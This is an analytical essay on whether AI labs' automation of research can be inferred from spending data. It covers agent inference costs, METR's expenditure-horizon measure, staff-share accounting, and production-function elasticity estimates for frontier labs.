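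The median is also a poor guide to the total, because a few people use far more than the rest. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day, they add at least $700 to the average. The 40 percent between the median and the 90th percentile use at least $600 each, which adds at least another $240. The average is therefore at least $940 a day, or $235,000 a year at list prices, even if everyone below the median uses nothing. The true average could be much higher, since OpenAI does not say how much the heaviest users spend.

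OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a researcher, including those who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its figures cover most but not all use of coding agents. They come closer to measuring agent inference than Anthropic's figure does, because they exclude bulk jobs such as generating training data. But they still measure what researchers use, so a researcher whose agent spends $600 a day without making progress counts the same as one whose agent finishes a week's work for the same amount.

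### What agents and people achieve per dollar

Finding out whether the money is well spent requires comparing what agents and people achieve with it. In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, proposed a measure for this called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a result by the same amount. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does.

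METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated what progress costs when people make it. In interviews, two leading contestants said they had spent about 24 hours on each of six improvements, which together sped up training by 9.8 percent. METR combined the interviews with other estimates and settled on 16 hours of work for each 1 percent speedup. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

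METR then gave six AI models the record-holding program from March 2026 and let each work alone for up to five days and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chips. METR recorded how much faster the program had become at each level of spending, and reran the agents' solutions to remove gains that were only noise.

Finally, it looked for the point where the agent's results met the human cost line. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that point at $3,300, and a person paid that amount would be expected to achieve a speedup of about 1.3 percent. GPT‑5.5 reached it at $2,300. Two older models, GPT‑5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, so their horizon was zero.

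The horizon exists because agents tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then stall, while people make steadier progress. If an agent were better value than people at every budget, the two lines would never meet and METR would need another measure.

The amounts depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If each 1 percent improvement cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120. If it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR's headline figures also count improvements that the contest's maintainer would have rejected. He would have accepted about 60 percent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50 percent of that from GPT‑5.5.

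In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the agents' spending went on experiments rather than tokens, partly because METR gave the agents continuous access to 32 chips, which they used wastefully. Pricing tokens at a lab's own cost instead of list price would therefore change the total little. If tokens made up $2,000 of a $10,000 run, a lab paying 15 percent of list price would save $1,700. The human line leaves out chips, but including them would add fairly little. The two contestants each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and set about 25 records between them, which comes to roughly $300 a record, compared with about $3,600 for 24 hours of work.

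METR also describes a "cost saving" measure, which is closer to what an agent is worth to a lab. Suppose an agent achieves the first 1 percent for $500, but each further 1 percent would cost more than the $2,500 a person would need. The lab should stop the agent at $500 and hand the problem to a person. It has bought $2,500 worth of progress for $500, so the agent has saved it $2,000. If the lab let the agent spend another $2,000 without finding anything, the saving would disappear, but someone judging the agent's work by its token and chip bills would think it had done five times as much.

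METR's results don't measure how much agents help inside labs, where people direct them. METR did not test people and agents working together, which may produce better results than either alone. Much research also has no single score to improve. Anthropic alone has since released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, so the models METR tested are already out of date. But METR's method compares results with spending, which neither the list-price figures nor the accounts can do.

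### Falling prices

Comparisons over time are harder because the price of a token keeps changing. One index of token prices fell from over $2 per million tokens in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September, according to ITPro. Willison reports that Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20 percent less than the previous version. Newer models can also finish a job with fewer tokens. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency, while "preserving our margins". If margins held, Anthropic's own costs must have fallen about as fast as its prices.

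Changes in the average price of tokens make growth in list-price figures hard to interpret. If the average price of the tokens Anthropic uses internally halved between January and September, a 250-fold rise in value means a 500-fold rise in tokens. If staff moved to more expensive models, the number of tokens grew by less. A lab could remove the effect of price changes by valuing every month's tokens at one month's prices, as statisticians do when they adjust national income for inflation. It would still have to allow for models that do more with each token.

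If the cost of agents' work falls as fast as the amount of work grows, a lab's accounts can show no growth at all. Suppose a lab's agents write 1,000 programs a week at $39 each, which comes to $39,000. A year later, the cost of a program has fallen tenfold to $3.90, and the agents write 10,000 a week. The lab still spends $39,000 a week. If nothing else in its budget has changed, its staff share and combined labour share are also unchanged, although its agents now do ten times as much work.

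## How agent spending changes the staff share

A lab's total research spending (T) is the sum of staff cost (W), agent inference (I) and all other research compute (X), which includes experiments, final training runs and synthetic data. I is what the lab pays for the chips that run its agents, because that is the amount its accounts record. The formulas below still hold if X also includes costs other than compute.

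staff share = W ÷ T

combined labour share = (W + I) ÷ T

Suppose a lab starts using agents and changes nothing else. Its staff share used to be W ÷ (W + X). The payroll is the same as before, but the total is now larger by I. The new staff share is the old one multiplied by a second fraction:

W ÷ T = [W ÷ (W + X)] × [(W + X) ÷ T]

W + X is everything except agent inference, or T − I, so the second fraction equals 1 − I/T:

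W ÷ T = [W ÷ (W + X)] × (1 − I/T)

When agent inference takes a given fraction of the budget, the staff share therefore shrinks by that fraction of its original value. If staff would take 30 percent of the budget without agents, and agents take 5 percent of the new total, the staff share is 30 × 0.95, or 28.5 percent. If agents took 20 percent, the staff share would still be 24 percent.

Adding agents lowers the staff share but raises the combined labour share, which equals 1 − X/T. In this example, the combined share rises from 30 percent to 33.5 percent. An extra dollar spent on experiments lowers both shares. This difference could help someone who knew the value of I to distinguish automation from the scaling of experiments, but published accounts give, at best, only W and the sum of I and X.

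### Five cases

The first lab in the table spends $30 million on research staff and $70 million on research compute, and uses no agents. The other rows show four changes to its budget. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Staff (W) | Agent inference (I) | Other research compute (X) | Total (T) | Staff share | Compute share | Combined labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
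| Base | 30 | 0 | 70 | 100 | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Automation | 30 | 20 | 70 | 120 | 25% | 75% | 41.7% |
| Scaling of experiments | 30 | 0 | 90 | 120 | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Replacement by cheaper agents | 20 | 5 | 70 | 95 | 21.1% | 78.9% | 26.3% |
| Automation hidden by rising pay | 45 | 20 | 85 | 150 | 30% | 70% | 43.3% |

The automation and scaling labs both report $30 million for staff and $90 million for compute, so even someone with the dollar amounts could not tell them apart. A lab that split the extra $20 million between agents and experiments would report the same two figures, and its combined labour share would be between 25 and 41.7 percent.

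In the replacement case, the lab cuts a third of its payroll and agents do the same work for half the money. Its staff share falls further than any other lab's, although it spends only $5 million on agents. The payroll cut alone would have lowered the share to 22.2 percent, and the agents' cost lowers it by only another 1.2 points.

The combined labour share falls too, from 30 to 26.3 percent, because the lab now pays $25 million for labour that used to cost $30 million. Someone who knew the agent inference spending and looked for a rise in the combined share would therefore miss this kind of automation. The test works when agents add to the labour bill, but when they reduce it, an outsider also needs to know how the payroll and the amount of work changed.

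Measured in dollars, the lab with rising pay has automated as much as the automation lab, but its staff and compute shares are the same as the base lab's. If pay had not risen, its staff share would have been 22.2 percent. Pay might rise because researchers who direct agents have become more valuable, or because the lab has just gone public and recorded several years of stock grants at once. The lab's total budget has grown by half, but a lab that only hired more people and ran more experiments could grow by the same amount.

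So neither a falling nor a flat staff share proves whether a lab is automating research. Outsiders also have less information than the table provides, since it shows each lab before and after the change. Cunningham and colleagues say that the available estimates of labs' research spending do not yet track it over time. They add that no ready-made price index suits such spending, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages do not. Without one, an outsider who sees a payroll rise from $30 million to $45 million can't tell whether the lab hired more people or paid the same people more. The table also leaves out how labs respond to price changes, because working that out requires an economic model.

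### Why cheap agents leave a faint trace

Agents can do a great deal of work for very little money. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. In the formula, the effect of that effort on the staff share depends on the price of an agent's workday.

If the base lab used 5.7 agent workdays for each human one, and an agent's day cost as much as a researcher's, the lab would spend $171 million on agents and its staff share would fall to 11 percent. At a tenth of the researcher's cost, the share would be 25.6 percent, and at a hundredth it would be 29.5 percent. In the earlier example, the agent's program cost about a quarter of 1 percent as much as the researcher's week. At that ratio, the staff share would be 29.9 percent, too small a change for an outsider to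 notice.

The share of tasks that agents do is therefore a poor guide to their share of spending. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase in November 2026. A lab could reach that level whether it spent half its research budget on agents or 1 percent.

The staff share may not fall if the lab can't get more chips. Suppose the base lab has a fixed $70 million of compute and moves $10 million of it from experiments to agents. Staff still take $30 million of the $100 million budget. The formula still holds, but both of its parts change. Excluding agents, the staff share rises to 33.3 percent because the lab runs fewer experiments, and the agents' 10 percent of the budget brings it back down to 30. The combined labour share rises to 40 percent, but the published accounts don't change.

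Agents can also get more research out of the lab's existing chips. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because chips sit idle between runs, during debugging and after jobs fail. An agent that restarts a failed run overnight reduces this idle time on chips the lab is already paying for. W, I and X stay the same except for spending on the agent's tokens.

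The size of a change in the staff share is also a poor guide to the effects of the automation behind it. Chan and colleagues describe a lab that has automated most research tasks but still depends on people for one, such as setting the overall direction, and that task holds back all the others. Automating it could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measurements. If only a few senior researchers did it, the cost of the agents that replaced them might be too small to detect.

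### How large agent inference could be

As far as the accounts show, agent inference could be any share of a lab's research compute. A possible upper limit comes from an online discussion in early 2025 about whether AI would soon speed up AI research. One participant, who thought it could, predicted that labs would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference.

If X is at least five times I, then I and X together are at least 6I. The total, T, also includes staff, so I/T is at most one sixth. By the formula, agent inference could then lower the staff share by at most a sixth of its value, for instance from 30 percent to 25.

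An outsider who knows the staff share can set a tighter limit on the combined labour share. A lab with a staff share of 25 percent spends the other 75 percent on compute. Under the five-to-one rule, agents can take at most a sixth of that, or 12.5 percent of the budget, so the combined labour share is between 25 and 37.5 percent. The automation lab in the table, at 41.7 percent, and the lab with rising pay both break the rule. The automation lab's other compute costs only 3.5 times as much as its agents.

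Under the five-to-one rule, agents' cost can explain only a modest part of a large fall in the staff share, unless the payroll has also shrunk. Suppose the base lab keeps its payroll at $30 million and its staff share drops to 20 percent. Its compute spending must have risen from $70 million to $120 million. Agents could account for at most $20 million of that $50 million increase, so at least $30 million went to something else.

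All of this depends on the number five, which came from the participant's reply to an objection that labs' chips were already busy around the clock, so running agents would take compute away from experiments. The participant estimated the cost of one person's team of 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models. Each copy would write 70 tokens a second for a quarter of the time and wait for experiments the rest of the time. At $15 per million tokens written, and ignoring the cheaper tokens the model reads, the 50 copies would cost about $400,000 a year.

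Another participant asked what would happen if the lab spent an equal $400,000 on chips for experiments. Each agent would get $8,000 a year, enough to rent roughly one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, during the 18 hours a day when the agent was waiting. The participant wondered whether many unreliable agents with one chip each would achieve more than a few top researchers with tens of thousands of chips.

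The five-to-one prediction came in response. In its supporting example, each researcher has 2,000 chips running all year at $2 an hour each, which costs about $35 million, or 88 times the cost of the 50 agents. The example shows that experiments could easily cost far more than agents, but not why the ratio should never drop below five.

The limit depends heavily on that number. If other compute costs at least r times as much as agents, agents can make up at most 1/(1 + r) of the budget. That maximum is half when r is 1, a third when r is 2, and about 1 percent when r is 88.

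At that last ratio, automation would barely change the staff share of spending. The researcher from the earlier example costs $800,000 a year, including her stock. If her cost is added to that of the 2,000 chips, she accounts for 2.23 percent of the spending without the 50 agents and 2.21 percent with them. In a calculation from the same discussion, staff spend half their time waiting for training runs and half writing code, and making the coding ten times faster raises their output by about 80 percent. The staff share could therefore fall by only 0.02 percentage points while output rose by that much.

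The prediction was about the time when AI systems could do most of a research engineer's job, and it may not hold once agents also choose the experiments and interpret the results. The participant expected a ratio well above five unless models needed heavy "test-time compute", which means using many more tokens on each problem.

By August 2026, an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile was using $1.75 million of inference a year at list prices, more than four times the cost of the 50 agents imagined in the 2025 example. To keep other research compute at five times inference, that researcher would need $8.75 million of it a year, or about 500 chips running all year at $2 an hour. If the lab's own cost of inference were 15 percent of list price, about 75 chips would be enough. OpenAI is large enough that either number is plausible, but it does not have to provide that many.

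METR's speedrun test gives some support to the rule. In most runs, the agents' experiments cost 2.3 to 9 times as much as their tokens did at list prices. If METR had paid only 15 percent of list price for the tokens, the ratio of experiment costs to token costs would have been above 15. But METR gave its agents more chips than they used well, so a lab that rationed chips would have a lower ratio.

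The rough estimate for Anthropic suggests the opposite. Internal use of Claude may have cost nearly $1 billion a month by September 2026, more than a sixth of the company's combined spending on compute and staff, and research is only part of that spending. If the estimate is about right and agents doing research work accounted for two thirds of the use, Anthropic had already passed the one-sixth limit.

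## Whether an economic model can recover automation from spending shares

An accounting formula adds up the parts of a lab's budget but doesn't explain why the lab chose those amounts. To infer automation from the staff share, an outsider needs a theory of how labs respond when one research input becomes cheaper or more useful than another. Economists build such theories around a production function, a formula that relates the quantity of output to the quantities of inputs.

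The simplest version of the model for an AI lab has two inputs, cognitive work and experiments. Cognitive work is the planning, coding and interpreting that people and agents do. Experiments use the rest of the lab's research compute, including final training runs.

### One number and two unknowns

Let θ stand for the combined labour share, (W + I) ÷ T, which is the share of spending that goes to cognitive work. Let a be the agents' part of that cognitive spending, I ÷ (W + I). People get whatever part of θ the agents don't, so:

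staff share = θ(1 − a)

If a lab's staff share is 20 percent, θ could be 20 percent with no agents, 40 percent with agents taking half of it, or 80 percent with agents taking three quarters. An outsider can conclude only that θ is at least 20 percent and a is at most 80 percent. Next year's accounts won't help, because each year's staff share depends on that year's unknown θ and a.

Scaling up experiments lowers θ and does not change *a*, while automation raises *a* and, as in the earlier cases, can move θ in either direction. If an outsider could predict θ from prices, which are easier to find than budgets, they could then calculate *a* by division.

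### How labs respond to cheaper cognitive work

The usual formula for predicting θ is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

research effort = [γE<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)C<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here C is the amount of cognitive work, E is the amount of experiments, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight experiments carry. The elasticity of substitution is σ. When cognitive work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to experiments, a lab that minimises its costs uses about σ percent more of it per experiment. (At exactly 1 the formula no longer works as written, and economists replace it with E<sup>γ</sup>C<sup>1−γ</sup>.)

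Spending is price times quantity, so a price cut lowers the share of spending on cognitive work unless the lab buys enough extra to make up for it. If σ is below 1, it doesn't. If σ is above 1, it buys so much more that the share rises. For a lab that minimises its costs:

θ ÷ (1 − θ) = constant × (price of cognitive work ÷ price of experiments)<sup>1−σ</sup>

Suppose θ starts at 0.40, so the lab spends two thirds as much on cognitive work as on experiments. Agents then cut the price of cognitive work to a quarter. With an elasticity of 0.5, the spending ratio is multiplied by (1/4)<sup>0.5</sup> = 0.5, and θ falls to 0.25. With an elasticity of 2, it is multiplied by (1/4)<sup>−1</sup> = 4, and θ rises to about 0.73. In the table, 60 percent of cognitive spending goes to agents after the change, whatever the elasticity.

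| Elasticity | Cognitive work per experiment | θ | Staff share if a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as much | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4 times as much | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 16 times as much | 0.73 | 0.29 |

All three labs have shifted the same share of their cognitive spending to agents, yet one reports a staff share nearly three times that of another. An outsider who assumed that θ had stayed at 0.40 would estimate the agents' share of cognitive spending at 75 percent for the lab with the lowest staff share and 27 percent for the lab with the highest.

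Even if the lab published θ, a fall from 0.40 to 0.25 would not show whether agents had caused it. Agents that cut the price of cognitive work to a quarter would produce this fall if the elasticity were 0.5, but if it were 2, halving the price of chips would produce the same fall in a lab that used no agents.

### Cheaper chips and larger experiments

In this model, cheaper chips raise the compute share only when σ is above 1. Suppose chip prices fall to a quarter of their level in a lab without agents. The compute share rises from 60 to 86 percent if σ is 2, but falls to 43 percent if σ is 0.5, because the lab gets the experiments it needs for less money and has limited use for more experiments.

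Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that researchers need to test ideas near the scale of the lab's best models, because methods that work on small models can fail on large ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore measure experiments by the number of near-frontier runs a lab could do, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its frontier training run. They multiply this by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller trials. If trials with a thousandth of the compute are good enough, the same chips provide a thousand times as many experiments.

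On this view, the price of an experiment is the price of a chip-hour times the number of chip-hours it takes. If frontier models grow fourfold and nothing else changes, experiments become four times as expensive. With an elasticity of 0.5, θ falls from 0.40 to 0.25, just as it did when agents made cognitive work four times cheaper, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two prices.

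An outsider could not detect this change from chip prices. A chip-hour costs the same as before but contributes a quarter as much to research, which economists would classify as a shift in technology. Such shifts could be large. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, while the computing that chips deliver per dollar grows about 1.3-fold. At those rates, the cost of a frontier-sized run rises about 3.5-fold each year. With wages unchanged and an elasticity of 0.5, one year of this would lower θ from 0.40 to 0.26 without any automation. Labs can avoid part of this cost increase by getting better at extrapolating from small trials.

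Agents weaken the effect of chip prices on θ because they, like experiments, run on chips. If chip prices halve in a lab where θ is 0.40 and agents account for 60 percent of cognitive spending, experiments cost half as much, but cognitive work still costs 70 percent as much as before because wages haven't changed. Cognitive work becomes 1.4 times as expensive relative to experiments, compared with twice as expensive in a lab without agents. With an elasticity of 2, θ falls to 0.32 instead of 0.25. If agents did all the cognitive work, cheaper chips would leave θ unchanged at any elasticity.

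If people and agents keep dividing the work as before, this lab's staff share rises from 16 percent to about 18, because the agents' bill has halved and the payroll hasn't. The lab would probably respond by giving agents more work, which would push the staff share back down. Predicting the outcome therefore requires another elasticity, between people and agents.

### Why time series cannot separate the explanations

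Economists met this difficulty long before AI, when they tried to explain how countries divide their income between workers and owners of capital. *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) is the standard reference for the result that economists cannot infer both the elasticity of substitution and the bias of technical change from prices and quantities over time without further assumptions. Technical change is biased when it raises one input's usefulness more than another's.

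Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, trace the theorem to a 1965 manuscript by Diamond and McFadden, and compare the problem it describes to drawing a demand curve from past prices and sales. Sales might have risen because the price fell or because people came to want the product more, and the data are consistent with either explanation.

The CES formula shows why the theorem holds. Let B stand for the productivity of cognitive work and A for the productivity of a chip-hour. What matters to the lab is the price of each input per unit of useful work, so the formula becomes:

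θ ÷ (1 − θ) = constant × [(wage ÷ B) ÷ (chip price ÷ A)]<sup>1−σ</sup>

An outsider can look up wages and chip prices but not A or B. For any elasticity other than 1, some change in B ÷ A makes the formula fit the data perfectly. Suppose the price of chips relative to wages falls to a quarter of its earlier level, and θ falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Every row of the table fits both changes exactly.

| Assumed elasticity | Required change in the productivity of cognitive work relative to chip-hours |
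|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 16-fold |
| 1.25 | falls to a quarter |
| 1.5 | none |
| 2 | doubles |

If σ is assumed to be 1.5, the lab only responded to cheap chips, but if it is assumed to be 0.5, technology changed enormously. Even an enormous change wouldn't prove automation, because a 16-fold rise in B ÷ A could mean either that agents made each researcher far more productive or that experiments grew until a chip-hour achieved a sixteenth of what it used to. A longer series wouldn't settle the question, since each added year has its own unknown B ÷ A. A measure of research output would determine A and B separately for any chosen σ, but it wouldn't show which σ is correct.

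### The assumptions economists add

Most economists who estimate the elasticity avoid the theorem by restricting how technology can change. According to *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018), the literature that assumes technical change is neutral, meaning that it favours no input, is much larger than the one the paper belongs to. For an AI lab, that assumption rules out both explanations that an outsider wants to tell apart.

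Other economists allow a bias but assume that it grows steadily, so they represent it with a linear time trend. Grossman and Oberfield report that such studies typically put the elasticity between capital and labour below 1. They object that this approach assumes the problem away, since nobody can test whether the bias grows steadily without already knowing σ. The trend may also absorb the long-run response to prices, so that the estimate captures only the short-run response, which is usually weaker. A steady trend would be particularly hard to defend at Anthropic, given the 250-fold rise in the value of its internal use.

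Comparisons between countries have produced higher estimates. Karabarbounis and Neiman found an elasticity above 1 by comparing long-run changes in the price of investment goods with changes in capital's share of income. They assumed either that technology raised the productivity of labour and capital equally or that it improved labour alone. Glover and Short used similar methods but selected the data differently or allowed for changes in real interest rates, and found an elasticity slightly below 1. For AI labs, the assumption that only labour improves would mean that a chip-hour contributes the same to research every year, however large the frontier models become.

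Another approach uses price differences unrelated to technology. Wages differ between towns partly because some towns are nicer to live in, which doesn't affect how a factory's machines work, so economists can see how factories respond to wages alone. Studies using this kind of variation put the elasticity within a factory at 0.3 to 0.5. For US manufacturing as a whole, Oberfield and Raval (2012) estimate about 0.7, stable since 1970. The sector-wide figure is higher because when wages rise, factories that rely on machines also gain business from those that rely on workers.

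This method relies least on guesses about technology, but it requires data from many producers facing different prices. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and they compete for many of the same researchers and rent similar chips. An elasticity estimated for factories is also weak evidence about laboratories, where researchers choose between thinking harder about each experiment and running more experiments.

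Some economists think the theorem discouraged people too much. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, simulated economies with a known elasticity and tested which methods could recover it. Estimating the production function together with the equations for how firms choose their inputs worked better than estimating a single equation, especially when they expressed every variable relative to a common baseline. Grossman and Oberfield count this among the more sophisticated versions of the same approach, because the economist still has to assume a pattern for how productivity changes. The method also requires a measure of output, such as national income for a country, and AI labs have no agreed unit of research progress.

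Adding agents gives the model three inputs, which are people, agents and experiments. Treating people and agents as a single input, cognitive work, is safe only if the number of experiments doesn't affect how well agents substitute for people. That seems doubtful, since the researcher in the earlier example ran ten times as many trials once agents set them up.

Grossman and Oberfield describe a similar problem with machines and buildings. Machines have fallen in price faster than buildings, and capital's share of income has risen in industries that rely on machines. That suggests an elasticity above 1, but only if machines and buildings form a single input separate from labour. If machines replace unskilled workers and complement skilled ones, the same evidence does not show whether capital as a whole replaces labour.

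### Whitfill and Wu's estimates for AI labs

Whitfill and Wu wanted the elasticity for a different reason, to judge whether AI progress could feed on itself if better software lets a lab run ever more AI researchers on the same chips. They argue that this is plausible if cognitive work can replace experiments (σ above 1), and implausible if the two are complements, because research would then stall for lack of experiments. They collected data on OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, though the periods they list add up to 25.

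They assumed that labs minimise costs, which leads to an equation that they could estimate:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ chip price)

σ is 2 if compute per employee rises by 2 percent whenever the cost of staff rises by 1 percent relative to the cost of chips. The equation includes a separate constant for each lab to allow for lasting differences between labs. Whitfill and Wu also estimated a version for frontier experiments that adds the lab's training compute to the right-hand side.

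Whitfill and Wu had little good data. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a financial data company, whose figures included product and operations staff. They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using that year.

The research compute figures were the least reliable. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

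| Data used | Elasticity, research compute as the input | Elasticity, frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two main estimates of the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, 2.58 and −0.10, have opposite implications. An elasticity of 2.58 would make staff and compute strong substitutes. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

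Both estimates reflect the same history, in which labs spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, so the growing share is what we would expect if compute and labor were substitutes. But frontier models grew so fast that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and a growing share of spending on something that is getting more expensive suggests that compute and labor are complements.

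Whitfill and Wu's results for frontier experiments are similar in every variation they tried, but their results for research compute are not, although they say both are. When they calculated chip prices differently, the elasticity for research compute fell from above 1, which indicates substitutes, to 0.89, which indicates complements. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out an elasticity below 1. When they tried to isolate the effect of wages by using local pay for skilled workers instead of the labs' own wages, the elasticities were 2.77 for research compute and 0.13 for frontier experiments, close to the main results.

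The paper gives one argument for preferring the version with frontier experiments. If research compute alone were the right input, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes drastically. However, research compute in the paper's data is always a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation and cancels. The estimate then depends only on how headcount moved with prices when training compute is held fixed. Any error in the training figures also enters both sides and can shift the result. Separate records of research compute would make the test more convincing.

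Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and warn that the frontier-experiments estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the estimate, because each lab's constant would absorb it. The ratio's level is doubtful, since one reader of an early version calculated that the method implies about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI over 2023 and 2024, while press reports put the figure at $1 billion for 2024 alone.

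The assumption that labs minimise costs at market prices is also questionable. Some labs got part of their compute through partnerships with cloud companies, and the stock they pay staff with has risen greatly in value. A lab that is doubling its staff every year may be limited by how fast it can train new people, whatever their wages. Better algorithms may also make each chip-hour of research go further. If so, the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the rental price, and allowing for that would pull the estimate of 2.58 towards 1.

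Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows as training runs get larger, which is where the two versions of the model differ.

The estimates differ enough to reverse a conclusion about automation. Suppose a lab without agents has a staff share of 40 percent. Chips then halve in price, frontier models stay the same size, and the staff share falls to 25 percent. If agents' work costs as much as people's, an elasticity of 2.58 predicts a θ of 0.18. This is below the new staff share, so the fall in chip prices more than accounts for the change without any automation. An elasticity of zero predicts a θ of 0.57, which would mean that agents account for 56 percent of cognitive spending.

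### Agent inference recorded as research compute

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research labour before 2025. They considered 2024 a borderline case, but leaving it out hardly changed the results. Anyone who repeated the exercise with accounts from 2026 would have a worse problem, because the accounts would record agents' work as research compute rather than labour.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and 100 units of experiment compute, and spends 40 percent of its budget on staff. The true elasticity is 0.5. The price of chips then halves relative to wages. Without agents, the lab would raise its experiment compute from 100 units to 141.

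If agents also start doing as much cognitive work as all 100 researchers, at the same cost per unit of work, the lab has twice the cognitive work and wants twice the experiments, which need 283 units of compute. The agents themselves use another 133 units, which is what 100 researchers' pay would buy at the new chip price. An outsider sees 100 employees and 416 units of research compute. Compute per employee has risen 4.2-fold while its relative price has halved, which implies an elasticity of about 2.1 and makes the two inputs look like strong substitutes when they are complements.

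Subtracting agent inference from research compute removes only part of the error. It leaves 283 units of compute for 100 employees and an elasticity of 1.5, which is still far too high. To get the right answer, the outsider must also count the agents' work as labour, which gives 283 units for the equivalent of 200 researchers.

If chips get cheaper as agents spread, the error makes inputs look easier to substitute than they are. If chips get more expensive, as they did for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, agents could still raise recorded compute per employee, which would make the estimate negative. In the version with frontier experiments, the direction of the error is unclear because agent use and training compute have grown together, and the regression could attribute the extra compute to either.

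Someone who took the estimated elasticity of 2.1 at face value would conclude that cheap chips explain the fall in the lab's staff share from 40 percent to 24 percent. They would see no sign of agents, even though automation by agents would have produced that estimate.

### Dividing chips between agents and experiments

So far the model has treated people and agents as a single input without explaining how a lab divides work between them. If agents could do everything people can for less money, a lab that minimised its costs would employ nobody. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, avoids this by splitting research into many tasks and assuming that agents can perform only some of them. *Capability* is the share of tasks they can perform, and *efficiency* is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of compute. The tasks are complements, so a lab cannot make up for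 neglecting one task by doing more of another.

In this model, compute includes only agent inference, not the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli leaves the division of chips between agents and other uses to future work, but the model can still show how quickly the benefit of giving agents more chips runs out.

When agents are plentiful, a lab does best to put people on the tasks that agents can't do and agents on the rest. Suppose agents can do half of the tasks, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. If agents supply as much work as the whole research staff, research capacity is twice what the staff could achieve alone. Ten times as much agent work raises it to 4.3 times, and a hundred times as much raises it to 5.5, but the limit is 5.9 however much agent work the lab adds. The lab should therefore stop adding agents well short of that limit and use its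 remaining chips for experiments.

More capable agents raise the limit, but the lab may need to give them more chips to benefit. If agents supply as much work as the staff and can do half of the tasks, learning to do more tasks adds nothing, because the same compute has to cover all of them. Beyond that point, people still do some tasks that agents could do, and research capacity stays at twice what the staff would have alone. The lab would then have a reason to move chips from experiments to agents, but its published staff share would not show the move.

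The model also gives a formula for a if the lab can buy as much of people's and agents' work as it likes at fixed prices. Tadepalli holds both amounts fixed, so this is an extension of the model. Spending on agents relative to staff is then:

a ÷ (1 − a) = [automated share of tasks ÷ remaining share] × (cost of agents' work ÷ cost of people's)<sup>1−σ</sup>

Here σ is the elasticity between tasks. The table shows a when σ is 0.61.

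| Cost of agents' work relative to people's | Half of tasks automated | 90 percent of tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 90% |
| One tenth | 29% | 79% |
| One hundredth | 14% | 60% |

The agents' share of cognitive spending rises with their capability and falls with their efficiency. So even if a lab published both θ and a, readers could not tell how many of its research tasks it had automated.

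The result also depends heavily on the elasticity between tasks. Tadepalli notes that no one has estimated it for AI research, and uses 0.61, a value from a model of the whole economy. The paper considers values from 0 to 0.83. If agents do 90 percent of tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, their share of spending, a, is 8 percent with an elasticity of 0 and 80 percent with an elasticity of 0.83.

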